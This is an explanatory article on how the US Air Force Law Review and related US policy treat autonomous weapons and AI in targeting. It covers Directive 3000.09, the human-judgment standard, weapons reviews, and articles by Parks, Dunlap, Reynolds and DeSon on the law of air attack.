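# The Air Force Law Review on autonomous weapons and AI in targeting

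## What is the Air Force Law Review, and what law and policy do its authors work with?

The *Air Force Law Review* is the law journal of the US Air Force's Judge Advocate General's School, at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama. It serves judge advocates, the officers who act as military lawyers and advise commanders, including on attacks. Its articles cover all of military legal practice. Some deal with the law of air attack, and a few with autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

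The journal's few articles on autonomous weapons matter because Air Force lawyers, some of whom wrote them, may one day have to tell a commander whether an aircraft can lawfully pick its own targets. These lawyers write in a personal capacity. Official US policy comes from other documents, chiefly a Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons and the department's Law of War Manual.

### The journal

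The journal began as the *JAG Bulletin* (JAG stands for Judge Advocate General, the Air Force's senior uniformed lawyer) and became the *JAG Law Review* in 1964. It took its present title with volume 16, number 1, in spring 1974, according to a library record for *The Air Force law review* (Air Force Judge Advocate General's School, 1974). The same record lists it as a recurring Air Force publication sold to the public through the government's printing office. A Japanese library record for the same serial lists it as semiannual from 1987. The School moved to one volume a year in 2011 and had stopped printing the journal by 2020.

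The Air Force Law Review (2012) invited manuscripts on any area of law of interest to military lawyers and paid nothing for them. Its guidance for contributors particularly encouraged Air Force judge advocates and civilian attorneys to write, because the journal belongs to their corps. The November 2020 submission guide kept the preference for Air Force lawyers. It also described a double-blind review, in which neither the author nor the reviewer learns the other's name, and instructed authors to obtain policy and security clearance where required.

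Blind review probably matters more here than at a civilian journal, since a colonel might otherwise review a captain's manuscript knowing the captain's rank. But it does not make the journal as independent as a university law review. The Air Force owns the publication and prefers its own lawyers as authors, and an officer who writes about a weapon the service wants to buy may have reasons for caution that no reviewer can remove. An office that clears an article has decided not to object to its release, which does not mean it agrees with the article. The clearance requirement may still deter some authors from attacking current policy, but it is hard to tell how often from the published volumes, because deterred articles never appear in them.

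It is unclear whether the journal is still active. Indexes of its contents end with volume 82, from March 2022. In August 2026, the library page of the Air Force Judge Advocate General's Corps invited submissions to *The JAG Reporter*, another of the School's publications, but did not mention the *Law Review*. *The JAG Reporter* publishes two articles a month, which its editor-in-chief and the School's leadership choose with practical use in mind. The *Law Review* may have become inactive while the School puts its effort elsewhere, or a volume may be late and the indexes out of date. The Corps' page contains no notice of closure.

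The Department of Defense rewrote its directive on autonomy in January 2023, ten months after the date of volume 82. Authors who wrote about autonomy up to that volume were therefore working with the original 2012 version.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law, which US military lawyers also call the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules recur in almost everything the journal has published on air attack, and a single strike can illustrate them. Suppose an aircrew has orders to bomb an ammunition depot on the edge of a town. The depot is next to a clinic, and townspeople use the road between the two to reach a market.

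Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. For example, a crew may aim at a military depot but not at a clinic.

Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. For example, a strike on a depot holding a few crates of rifle rounds is unlawful if planners expect the blast to bring down a clinic full of people, even though the depot is a legitimate target.

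Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Here the planners might study recent imagery to confirm that the building still holds ammunition, choose a smaller bomb, or attack at night, when the market is shut and the road is empty.

Proportionality depends on what a commander could expect from a strike, given what he or she knew, or reasonably should have known, when ordering it. The number of dead does not settle the matter by itself. A reckless attack may violate the rule even if nobody dies, and there may be no violation when civilians are killed because of an honest and reasonable mistake. Commanders must also weigh lives against military advantage, and because the two have no common unit, reasonable officers can differ about the answer. Both features make the rule awkward to delegate to a machine, a difficulty that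 the journal's articles on autonomous aircraft discuss at length.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, codifies all three rules. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the core of the rules as customary law binding on every state, while disputing some details. The journal's authors therefore tend to argue from custom and US manuals where a European lawyer would cite the treaty.

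### How US policy defines an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Soon afterwards, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quoted its definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, could choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The version of 25 January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaces "a human operator" with "an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

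The test depends on what the weapon does after activation, not on whether it uses AI or any other technology. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles can therefore qualify as readily as a drone with a neural network on board. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande likewise describe the definition as functional rather than physical in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

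The department defines two further categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen, attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, but it still counts as autonomous under the directive. Writers often blur these distinctions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that different groups carelessly use the same words for different weapons, and that this could lead to dangerous oversights once a weapon is in the field.

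The directive covers armed systems and guided munitions but excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided bombs, mines, and any autonomous system that is not itself a weapon. The last exclusion matters most for AI, because it usually leaves out decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave the decision to a person. One example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. Bondar and Mande want the department to extend its definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. They argue that the choice to strike is increasingly made in such software, while officials still look for autonomy in the drone. Their argument is good for software that issues orders to weapons by itself, but weaker for software that only advises, since a person still makes the choice. The concern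 with advisory software is how much thought that person gives the choice, and a wider definition would do little to address it.

### The human-judgment standard

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The department spells out some of what it expects of designers. A weapon must complete its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intended; if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. Testing must take place in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures.

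The meaning of the standard depends mostly on the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, cites a paper from August 2018 in which the US government called it "a flexible term". According to the government, no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and every battlefield. The standard also doesn't require a person to steer the weapon or approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to use the weapon, and where, when and against what.

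Many states and campaigners prefer meaningful human control to the American standard of human judgment. Their standard requires people to keep sufficient control over the attack itself. The two standards can lead to the same conclusion in an easy case, but they differ when an aircraft leaves radio contact and attacks an hour later. A US official could say that the commander used judgment in sending it with limits on its area and targets, while a campaigner could answer that nobody controlled the strike. Neither standard has a threshold that would settle the disagreement. Defenders of the American wording consider its looseness an advantage because air-defence batteries and bombers require different kinds of human involvement.

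Critics consider the looseness a fault. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. A Department of Defense official likewise told reporters that the new text was "a clarification, not a major change". The journal's older articles are therefore less outdated than their dates suggest, at least on the standard they discuss.

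### Who has to approve a weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

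The department exempts several kinds of system from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel targets (objects such as missiles and drones, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed unmanned craft, again against materiel targets;
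- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

A battery that shoots down rockets over an airfield thus does not need approval from senior officials, but an aircraft that flies out to find, choose and bomb ground targets on its own does. The directive does not prohibit such an aircraft, however. A system that meets the department's design rules and receives the required approvals can go into service.

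*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three processes that people tend to confuse. The weapons review, a legal review that the United States has carried out as a matter of policy since 1974, determines whether forces could lawfully use the weapon. The senior review determines whether the weapon meets the department's policy on autonomy. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can and cannot do. The rules on attack still apply to a weapon that passes the weapons review, because a commander can use a lawful weapon unlawfully, for example by bombing a clinic.

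Machine learning complicates the senior review. A modified weapon needs new approval when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Military users have good reason to retrain a model on new battlefield data. But Wood and Hamilton note that testing can take longer than a company needs to produce the next version, and that small changes in the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. The need for new approval therefore depends heavily on how "substantially" is interpreted, and a programme office under pressure has a strong incentive to interpret it in a way that avoids another review. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside the firms so that review takes place during development instead of at the end.

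### Duties that bind people

The legal premise comes from the Law of War Manual, which the Defense Department's General Counsel first issued in 2015. According to the Manual, the rules on distinction and proportionality place obligations on persons rather than weapons, because an object cannot owe a duty. A weapon therefore doesn't have to be able to reach legal conclusions, but the person using it must be able to use it lawfully.

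The lawfulness of sending the aircraft against the depot therefore depends on whether the commander who launches it has good grounds to expect that civilian harm will not be excessive, not on whether its computer "understands" proportionality. The Manual adds that the duty to take feasible precautions may weigh more heavily on someone who uses a more autonomous weapon, and it mentions monitoring the weapon or making it shut itself down after a set time. Under the directive, too, those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

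The position is legally coherent, but it depends on the commander being able to predict how the weapon will behave. Commanders learn this largely from the testing that Wood and Hamilton describe as too slow for the models it is meant to check.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 may soon be out of date, or may already be. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It orders the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still treated the existing directive and its senior review as current, and public reporting has not established whether the department has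 since issued a new version.

The memorandum's declared aim is to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Yet it also calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", so the President has not told the department whether to keep or drop its central standard. Bondar and Mande read the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. That reading is generous, because the passage on accountability makes commanders responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention the law of attack. A classified annex was due within the same 90 days and may contain part of the answer.

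Congress may write the standard into statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, five days after the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". If it became law in that form, a secretary could no longer remove the standard by rewriting a directive, though the wording would be as flexible as before.

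### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The United States has resisted binding rules in those talks.

The latest round of talks ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise in which governments agreed to start discussing options for regulating the weapons but made no firm commitment to restrict them. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes a week of negotiation that ran into early Saturday morning and gave countries two years to suggest regulations, which could be legally binding or optional. Negotiators called this better than nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, had said before the talks that binding rules were urgent, and many governments and humanitarian groups were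 disappointed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

The agreement adds no duties beyond those an Air Force lawyer already applies. The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so either of those two governments can also block a binding text at the end of the two years.

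## What did the journal say about responsibility for air attacks before autonomous weapons?

Four articles the journal published between 1990 and 2010 show the outlook its later authors inherited. They cover who is to blame when bombs kill civilians, why commanders need lawyers to help choose targets, how an enemy can benefit from an attacker's restraint, and which new devices need legal review before use.

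### Responsibility for civilian deaths

W. Hays Parks, a Vietnam veteran who headed the Army's international law team, wrote the longest of the four. His *Air War and the Law of War* (1990) fills 226 pages of volume 32 with a history of the law of bombing and a sustained criticism of Additional Protocol I. Air Force lawyers still read him. One of them, Major R. Scott Adams, suggests in *W. Hays Parks and the Law of War* that perhaps nobody has had more influence on the American understanding of the law of war.

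Parks ranks three parties by their responsibility for civilians killed near a military target. The government that controls the civilian population comes first, the individual civilian second, and the attacker last. He reasons that a bomber crew rarely knows where civilians are and, apart from giving a warning, can do little to move them. A defending government can do much more. Britain moved more than 3.5 million people out of likely target areas between June and September 1939, and in late 1967 compulsory evacuation cut Hanoi's population from 600,000 to 400,000.

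The attacker still owes ordinary care. During Linebacker II, the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972, B-52 navigators had orders to bring their bombs home unless they were certain of the aiming point. Parks calculates that the campaign killed 0.08 civilians per ton of bombs, against 3.52 at Dresden in 1945 and 50.33 in the Tokyo raid of March 1945. But he warns against making this level of care a general rule. The United States had very limited aims in 1972 and approved only targets away from populated areas, but a treaty must also work in a war for national survival.

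Parks also doubts that the person who drops the bomb can usually judge proportionality. Before the Normandy landings, Allied aircraft bombed the Pas de Calais to make the Germans expect an invasion there. A pilot sent to bomb a bridge in a village could not have known what the deception was worth, and in his view only a commander at Eisenhower's level could weigh it against the villagers' lives.

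His example of proportionality done well is the 1972 attack on the Lang Chi power station in North Vietnam, where as many as 23,000 civilians might have died if the dam had burst. President Nixon demanded a guarantee that the dam would hold. The air commander would promise only a 90 percent chance, and Nixon approved the raid anyway. The crews put twelve laser-guided bombs through the roof of the power station and left the dam intact.

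Parks objects that Protocol I protects civilian property on the same level as civilian lives, so a commander might have to risk soldiers to spare an empty barn. He also objects that it requires "feasible" precautions without defining the word. NATO allies read "feasible" as letting commanders consider the success of the operation, but the Red Cross commentary on the treaty rejected that reading as too broad.

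Parks's most serious complaint is that the treaty shifts responsibility from the defender to the attacker. Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as shields, but under article 51(8) a violation does not release the other side from its duties towards civilians. Parks accepts that an enemy's crime does not excuse carelessness, though he objects that the treaty does not blame the defender for the resulting deaths. He argues that a defender who can pass the blame to the attacker has a reason to expose more civilians.

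Parks thinks it is hard to establish who caused a death in an air attack. North Vietnamese crews fired more than 1,100 surface-to-air missiles during Linebacker II, and those that missed fell to the ground, whole or in pieces. In guidance he drafted in 1983, Parks excluded three groups of civilians from the deaths to be weighed for proportionality: those killed by crashing bombers, those the enemy had placed around a target, and those working in or right beside it. The remaining deaths would breach proportionality only if they were so excessive as to amount to an intentional attack on civilians or a wanton disregard for their safety.

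These exclusions are the weakest part of his case. Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, argues that the whole purpose of proportionality is to protect people near lawful targets. A commander may still attack when they are present, but must weigh the expected harm to them. Colonel Ted Richard, an Air Force lawyer, sets out the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and U.S. Views on Targeting Law* (2021). Lederman has the stronger argument, because bombs aimed at military targets mostly kill people nearby, and a rule that ignored those people would protect hardly anyone.

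Parks's belief that such civilians accept the risk also fits badly with his own evidence. He describes Palestinian fighters in Beirut in 1982 who occupied the lower floors of apartment buildings and forced the tenants to stay upstairs. Those tenants had not accepted the risk, and the fighters' crime against them does not reduce the attacking air force's duty to them.

His warning about incentives is stronger, since defenders would use human shields more often if shields always prevented an attack. But proportionality still allows an attacker to strike a sufficiently valuable target after taking the people around it into account. The point about falling missiles is a good argument against judging a raid by the number of people killed, but a weaker one against Protocol I, under which a raid is judged by the harm its planners could have expected.

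Parks was inconsistent about whether proportionality was customary law. In 1986, according to the Lieber Institute article, he recorded the view that the rule was customary and applied to all states. In 1990 he reported an American military review's conclusion that it was not customary, and added that a domestic court would find the treaty's wording too vague to enforce. Human Rights Watch pointed out in its study of Gulf War bombing that US service manuals often follow the wording of Protocol I. American air forces now analyze proportionality before they strike. US practice on this point has gone against what Parks wrote in 1990, though Richard still finds his influence in nearly every current American interpretation of targeting law.

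### Lawyers in target planning

Parks believed that Protocol I's drafters wanted public outcry to restrain bombing, and that only democracies would feel that pressure. Colonel Charles Dunlap, a senior Air Force judge advocate writing in late 2001, saw the same pressure as a reason to obey the law. In *The Revolution in Military Legal Affairs*, he argued that news organisations could now send raw pictures of a war around the world before any government could censor or explain them. A democracy needs public support to keep fighting, and that support can collapse if people believe their forces are behaving inhumanely. Forces must therefore obey the law and be seen to obey it. Dunlap called this a practical, "even Machiavellian", necessity as well as the right thing to do.

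Commanders therefore needed lawyers who could apply the law quickly enough to keep up with an air campaign. Air Force lawyers had joined the operations centre and planning cells for the invasion of Panama in 1989, and in the Gulf War they evaluated targets and helped to write rules of engagement. Dunlap wanted lawyers to be routinely and physically present where staff set strategy, choose targets and direct the day's flying. Lawyers at individual air bases would not normally review targets, because they seldom see the overall plan or the intelligence behind it.

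The political scientist Richard Betts, reviewing a memoir of the Kosovo war in 2001, called the lawyers' role "alarming" and complained that they had constrained even the preparation of options. Dunlap answered that lawyers needed better training. He argued that a lawyer in an operations centre should study military history, weapons and strategy, and should distinguish what the law requires from what is merely prudent. A lawful strike may still be unwise because of its political consequences.

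That distinction addresses part of Betts's complaint, because a lawyer who presents caution as law takes a choice away from the commander. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether this happens. Dunlap mentions a dispute over a statue of Saddam Hussein that planners considered bombing in 1991. One historian wrote that Air Force lawyers had wrongly declared it a protected monument, but the senior lawyer involved replied that they had only asked for careful screening.

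A deeper weakness is that the appeal to public support gives a commander little reason to obey the law where there are no cameras, or where the public is too angry to care. Dunlap also thinks lawful conduct is right in itself, but most of his case for giving lawyers a larger role depends on this practical argument.

### Enemies who exploit restraint

If pictures of dead civilians can make a country lose a war, its enemy has a motive to produce such pictures. Jefferson Reynolds discusses this in a long article in volume 56, *Collateral damage on the 21st century battlefield* (2005), which uses the term "concealment warfare" for the use of civilians for shielding, sanctuary and deception.

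A state that values the law will sometimes leave an important target alone to avoid killing civilians. Its enemy notices, moves forces in among the population, and publicises or invents civilian deaths when an attack comes. Each target the attacker avoids helps the enemy survive and confirms that the method works. Reynolds expects this to prolong the war and possibly kill more soldiers and civilians than a firmer campaign would have. He therefore opposes humanitarian groups' attempts to put whole classes of civilian objects off limits. He recommends striking some targets those groups consider prohibited, making more use of new technology, including non-lethal weapons, and campaigning aggressively to expose false reports of civilian deaths.

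Reynolds identifies a real incentive, and Parks had collected many examples of it from Korea, Vietnam and Lebanon. But much of the restraint Reynolds describes is a choice. A commander who declines a lawful strike for political reasons could change that policy without any change in the rules. Reynolds's claim about longer wars is also hard to test, because nobody can observe how the same war would have gone with looser targeting.

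In his own article, Reynolds recounts how the belligerents in both world wars stretched the idea of a military objective to include civilian morale, and how raids based on that theory burned Hamburg and Dresden. Parks, who was not squeamish about bombing, thought attacks on morale were inefficient and largely unsuccessful. Widening the list of targets therefore has a poor record as a way of shortening wars, although Reynolds does not propose a return to bombing cities. Later authors in the journal discussed a related fear, that more precise weapons would lead the public and courts to demand ever more of the side that owns them.

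### What counts as a weapon

In "Bloodless Weapons?" (volume 66, 2010), Duncan Blake and Joseph Imburgia addressed an earlier stage, before anyone has chosen a target. They argued that certain capabilities need legal review even if they shed no blood, and examined the consequences of defining them as weapons.

The definition of a weapon matters because it determines whether a weapons review is required. A bomb plainly qualifies. Computer code that shuts down a power grid is less obvious because it wounds nobody directly, though patients may die if the grid supplies a hospital. Officials who think of weapons as things that explode could use the code without asking a lawyer. If it is classified as a weapon, a reviewer can forbid it or attach conditions, but the review also adds delay and paperwork.

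The main objection is practical. Brown and Metcalf (2014), both former senior legal advisers to American cyber forces, cite Blake and Imburgia in *Easier Said than Done* and stress that such academic discussion is hard to turn into concrete advice for commanders. Operators may write or alter code for a single mission, and a procedure designed for buying missiles would delay them.

The U.S. Air Force avoided part of the problem within about a year of the article. Its July 2011 instruction, *AFI51-402* (2011), changed the service's definition of a weapon and required legal review of cyber capabilities intended for use in operations, alongside weapons reviews. A lawyer can therefore examine a piece of code without first deciding whether it is a weapon.

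### Weapons reviews and AI

AI raises the same problem of definition. Article 36 of Protocol I requires its parties to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States denies that article 36 is customary law. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 countries have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews.

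Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, counts Israel's Iron Dome air defences as a single weapon system because their steps form an unbroken chain from detecting a rocket to shooting it down. AI decision-support systems are harder to classify. Israel has used Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza, Gospel to identify buildings and other structures as targets, and a third system, Where's Daddy?, to track people to their homes. In each case people made the final decision to attack.

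Buchan argues that all three are nevertheless "means" of warfare and need review because they directly affect a force's ability to attack, unlike software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. His argument is persuasive for states bound by article 36, but it has less force for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems, not means of warfare in general. A targeting program that Buchan thinks needs review could therefore go without an American weapons review unless officials treated it as an integral part of a weapon.

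Reviewers also have to decide when a changed system counts as new. Buchan would require another review after a material change, such as when software built to defend a state's own networks gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs. Making a drone lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one. Australia plans to continue reviews throughout an autonomous weapon's life. This seems safer for systems that keep learning in service, because their behaviour can shift without any deliberate change of function. Buchan warns of such emergent behaviour, but his test would require a review only if somebody noticed the shift and judged it material.

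Good test results are not enough either, because a system may distinguish soldiers from civilians reliably in trials for reasons its developers cannot explain, and then fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. An enemy may also disguise a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. If engineers cannot satisfy the reviewer on these points, Buchan suggests limiting the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or keeping it under direct human control throughout. If no such restriction is adequate, the state must not field the system.

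### Where the four agree and differ

All four articles advise the side that is attacking or buying weapons, and all leave legal judgment to people. They differ over how restraint affects the attacker. Dunlap expects lawful conduct to sustain a war effort, while Parks and Reynolds fear that an enemy will exploit excessive demands on the attacker. These positions are compatible if lawyers distinguish legal duties from voluntary caution, as Dunlap asked them to.

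The articles also differ on when the decisive judgment is made. Parks relies on the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway because he mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. After the war, an American tribunal acquitted him of that charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. Blake and Imburgia focus on a much earlier judgment, when a reviewer must decide whether forces could use a device lawfully but does not know who will use it or against what.

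## Can an autonomous aircraft obey the law of war, according to the journal?

Christopher Kovach's *Beyond Skynet* (volume 71) and Major Jason DeSon's *Automating the right stuff?* (volume 72), both published in 2014, deal with weapons that choose their own targets. DeSon, who considers fighter aircraft, doubts that a machine could follow the law of war well enough to be useful in combat, but he worries more about what would happen to the law if states insisted on a machine that always complied.

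### DeSon's robot pilot

On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone with a weapons bay, landed on an aircraft carrier off Virginia with no human controlling it. DeSon thought an aircraft that could attack targets on its own might soon follow, though none was known to exist. Two prominent documents had called that year for a ban or a moratorium on autonomous weapons, on the ground that such weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law. At a meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014, the Red Cross asked how a state could lawfully field such a weapon without a guarantee that it would comply.

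DeSon considers it more important to ask whether states should build machines that guarantee compliance. No air force can guarantee that its human pilots will always comply. He identifies three dangers: programmers would have to turn legal principles into formulas, the principles might tighten to a standard set for machines that human pilots could not meet, and the law on the use of force might change.

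The demand for a guarantee goes beyond existing law, which requires a commander to have good grounds for expecting a lawful result. Commanders have no such guarantee for bombs either. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, similarly argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction and define the weapons too broadly. An attack with a weapon that occasionally errs is not necessarily directed at civilians or indiscriminate.

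There is still a case for holding software to a higher standard than a pilot. One pilot's misjudgment usually affects one sortie, but a fault in a program can recur in every aircraft that runs it. That justifies stricter testing, although no amount of testing would be a guarantee.

DeSon uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon and focuses on the aircraft's ability to select and engage targets, since aircraft could already fly without a pilot. The Air Force's armed drones at the time relied on human operators, many of whom had flown F-15s or F-16s. His "robot pilot" would do the work they had done in those jets, fighting enemy aircraft and attacking ground targets. It would not tire or become overloaded with tasks, and it could react faster than a person.

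An autonomous aircraft would also take orders. "Robot pilots should be no different" from human ones in this respect, DeSon writes in a passage quoted by the law professor Thomas Simmons (2016). Simmons uses the passage to answer the fear that robot armies would keep fighting on their own, which he says would require a total failure of the chain of command. But unless its designers have foreseen the problem, an aircraft out of radio contact cannot refuse a plainly unlawful order or ask what a vague one means, as a human pilot can.

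### Writing the law as a formula

DeSon asks whether programmers would set a numerical limit on civilian casualties to determine when the machine could attack. A hypothetical example, not from DeSon, shows the problem with such a cap. Suppose programmers forbid an aircraft to make any attack expected to kill more than two civilians. The aircraft finds a parked truck carrying spare tyres and estimates that a strike would kill two civilians at a nearby stall. The cap permits the attack. On a later sortie, it finds a crew about to fire rockets at a camp housing hundreds of soldiers. A strike would stop the crew but would probably kill three civilians, so the cap forbids it.

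Proportionality may give the opposite answer to the cap in both cases. Two deaths are probably excessive for a load of tyres, while three may not be excessive if the attack would save hundreds of soldiers. The cap fails because it counts only the harm, without comparing it with the military advantage as the law requires.

A programmer could try a better formula that permits an attack only if *C* ≤ *kA*, where *C* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is a score for military advantage, and *k* is the number of deaths acceptable for each unit of advantage. This would at least treat the tyres and the rockets differently. But somebody has to choose *k*, and the law gives no figure. Somebody also has to keep *A* up to date, and a target's value can depend on plans the aircraft has no information about, like the Normandy deception in Parks's example of the village bridge.

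The formula also gives the same result for strikes with different risks. A strike certain to kill three people and a strike with a 1 percent chance of killing 300 both have an expected toll of three, though a commander might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

Caps can still be useful for determining when the aircraft must consult a person. The aircraft would then call headquarters about the rocket crew, and an officer could approve the strike. American commanders have similarly used casualty estimates to decide how senior the approving officer must be. But an air force has the most reason to want an autonomous aircraft where the enemy jams radio signals, which would also block the call.

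Much depends on how much of the attack people have planned before take-off, and DeSon treats planned and immediate attacks on ground targets separately. In a planned attack, staff choose the target, estimate the damage and select the bomb, with a lawyer available to advise. The aircraft then has to find the target and check that nothing important has changed. In an immediate attack, the target appears while the aircraft is flying, so a robot pilot acting alone would have to identify it and weigh the harm in minutes or seconds.

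The formula problem is therefore much worse in immediate attacks. When a drone only strikes the building its operator selected, people have already done most of the work of weighing lives against military advantage. An aircraft that hunts for mobile rocket launchers needs some substitute for their judgment. Training it on past human decisions would not avoid the difficulty, because the model would still contain a trade-off between lives and advantage, and a lawyer would find that trade-off harder to locate and correct than one in a written formula.

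### A standard that keeps rising

DeSon's fear that the law will tighten comes from the experience with drones. He says precise drone strikes have arguably led people to demand even more precision and a stricter reading of proportionality. He thinks robot pilots might raise expectations again, to "zero tolerance of collateral damage". In a passage that Simmons quotes, he suggests that public opinion at home and abroad may be moving towards "less toleration of any civilian casualties".

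Policy does not become law simply because a government follows it for a long time, although one part of his article is headed "Policy Becoming Law". A customary rule needs general practice by states and their acceptance that the law requires the practice. In 2013, for example, the Obama administration announced that outside areas of active hostilities it would strike terrorists only with near-certainty that no civilians would be killed or injured. It presented this as policy, and a later president could relax it without breaking any treaty or custom. Robot pilots with equally strict settings would not change custom either, as long as the states using them said the settings were a choice.

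However, states do not always say that a limit is voluntary, and courts or campaigners may treat years of consistent restraint as evidence of a legal duty. Governments that want to keep their freedom of action therefore have reason to state clearly which limits are voluntary.

The law can become more demanding without any new custom, because the duty to take feasible precautions depends on what an attacker is able to do. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), Davit Khachatryan illustrates this with Fury, an uncrewed aircraft that the defence company Anduril makes to fly alongside crewed fighters. Fury is "attritable", meaning that the Air Force can accept losing some. It can go ahead of the fighters, set off enemy radars and draw missiles that would otherwise force a pilot to dodge. The pilot then has time to check for civilians, reconsider the angle of attack or call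 off the strike.

A pilot with more information and more time is therefore accountable for more. A mistake that investigators would once have excused as unavoidable may now look careless. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox". DeSon was broadly right on this point, since better machines can raise the legal standard for the people who work with them.

But the same reasoning undermines his more alarming claim that human pilots may become unable to comply. What is feasible depends on the attacker's circumstances. If one pilot gets pictures from three wingmen and another has only his own radar, the law doesn't require him to notice what only her wingmen could see. She is held to a higher standard only if she can use the pictures. Khachatryan warns that people tend to trust a machine's suggestions, especially after it has performed well, and that a pilot supervising several wingmen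 may not notice when jamming or deception has corrupted their data.

Khachatryan offers no trial results showing that wingmen improve precautions in practice. He asks those who make the claim to test it under jamming and poor satellite navigation, with decoys and civilians present. Until they do, it is hard to say how much the standard has changed. Fury also differs from DeSon's robot pilot because, in Khachatryan's account, a human still decides whether to strike.

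DeSon's fear is strongest where a commander has a choice of aircraft, because attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack as well as in using them. If robot aircraft proved much better than people at avoiding civilian deaths, and a commander with several available still sent a human pilot to bomb a crowded district, a lawyer could argue that the commander had neglected a feasible precaution. Air forces have faced a similar argument about guided bombs, but owning some does not oblige them to use them in every attack. The argument for robot aircraft would be stronger for a crowded district, with suitable aircraft to spare, than for a remote airfield. It could lead commanders to stop using human pilots on some missions, but it would not make it unlawful for them to fly.

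Simmons welcomes the prospect that worries DeSon. He writes that robots might apply proportionality so well that the rules of engagement come to demand near-certainty of avoiding civilian deaths, and he opposes a treaty banning such robots. If they could meet that demand without losing battles, it is hard to see who would be worse off. The problem would arise when the robots were grounded or jammed and commanders had to send people under rules written for machines.

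DeSon ends his introduction by suggesting that the robot pilot may prove too complex to comply adequately with the law and may therefore not suit the mission. This is hard to reconcile with the danger that it will raise the legal standard for everyone else, since an aircraft that complied badly would be unlikely to raise it. Both worries could hold if designers guaranteed compliance by making the aircraft refuse every doubtful shot. It would then have an excellent legal record but be of little use to a commander, and the public might come to expect the same record from human pilots.

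### Airliners and targets beyond sight

DeSon tests a robot pilot's ability to tell targets apart with two cases, an encounter with a civilian airliner and an engagement beyond visual range. Human crews have misidentified targets. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it as climbing.

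The disaster supports both sides of the argument. A machine would not have misread the altitude out of fear, and might have held its fire. But a machine can act on a false signal, and it may lack background knowledge that would make a person hesitate, such as news that storms have pushed civilian flights off their usual routes.

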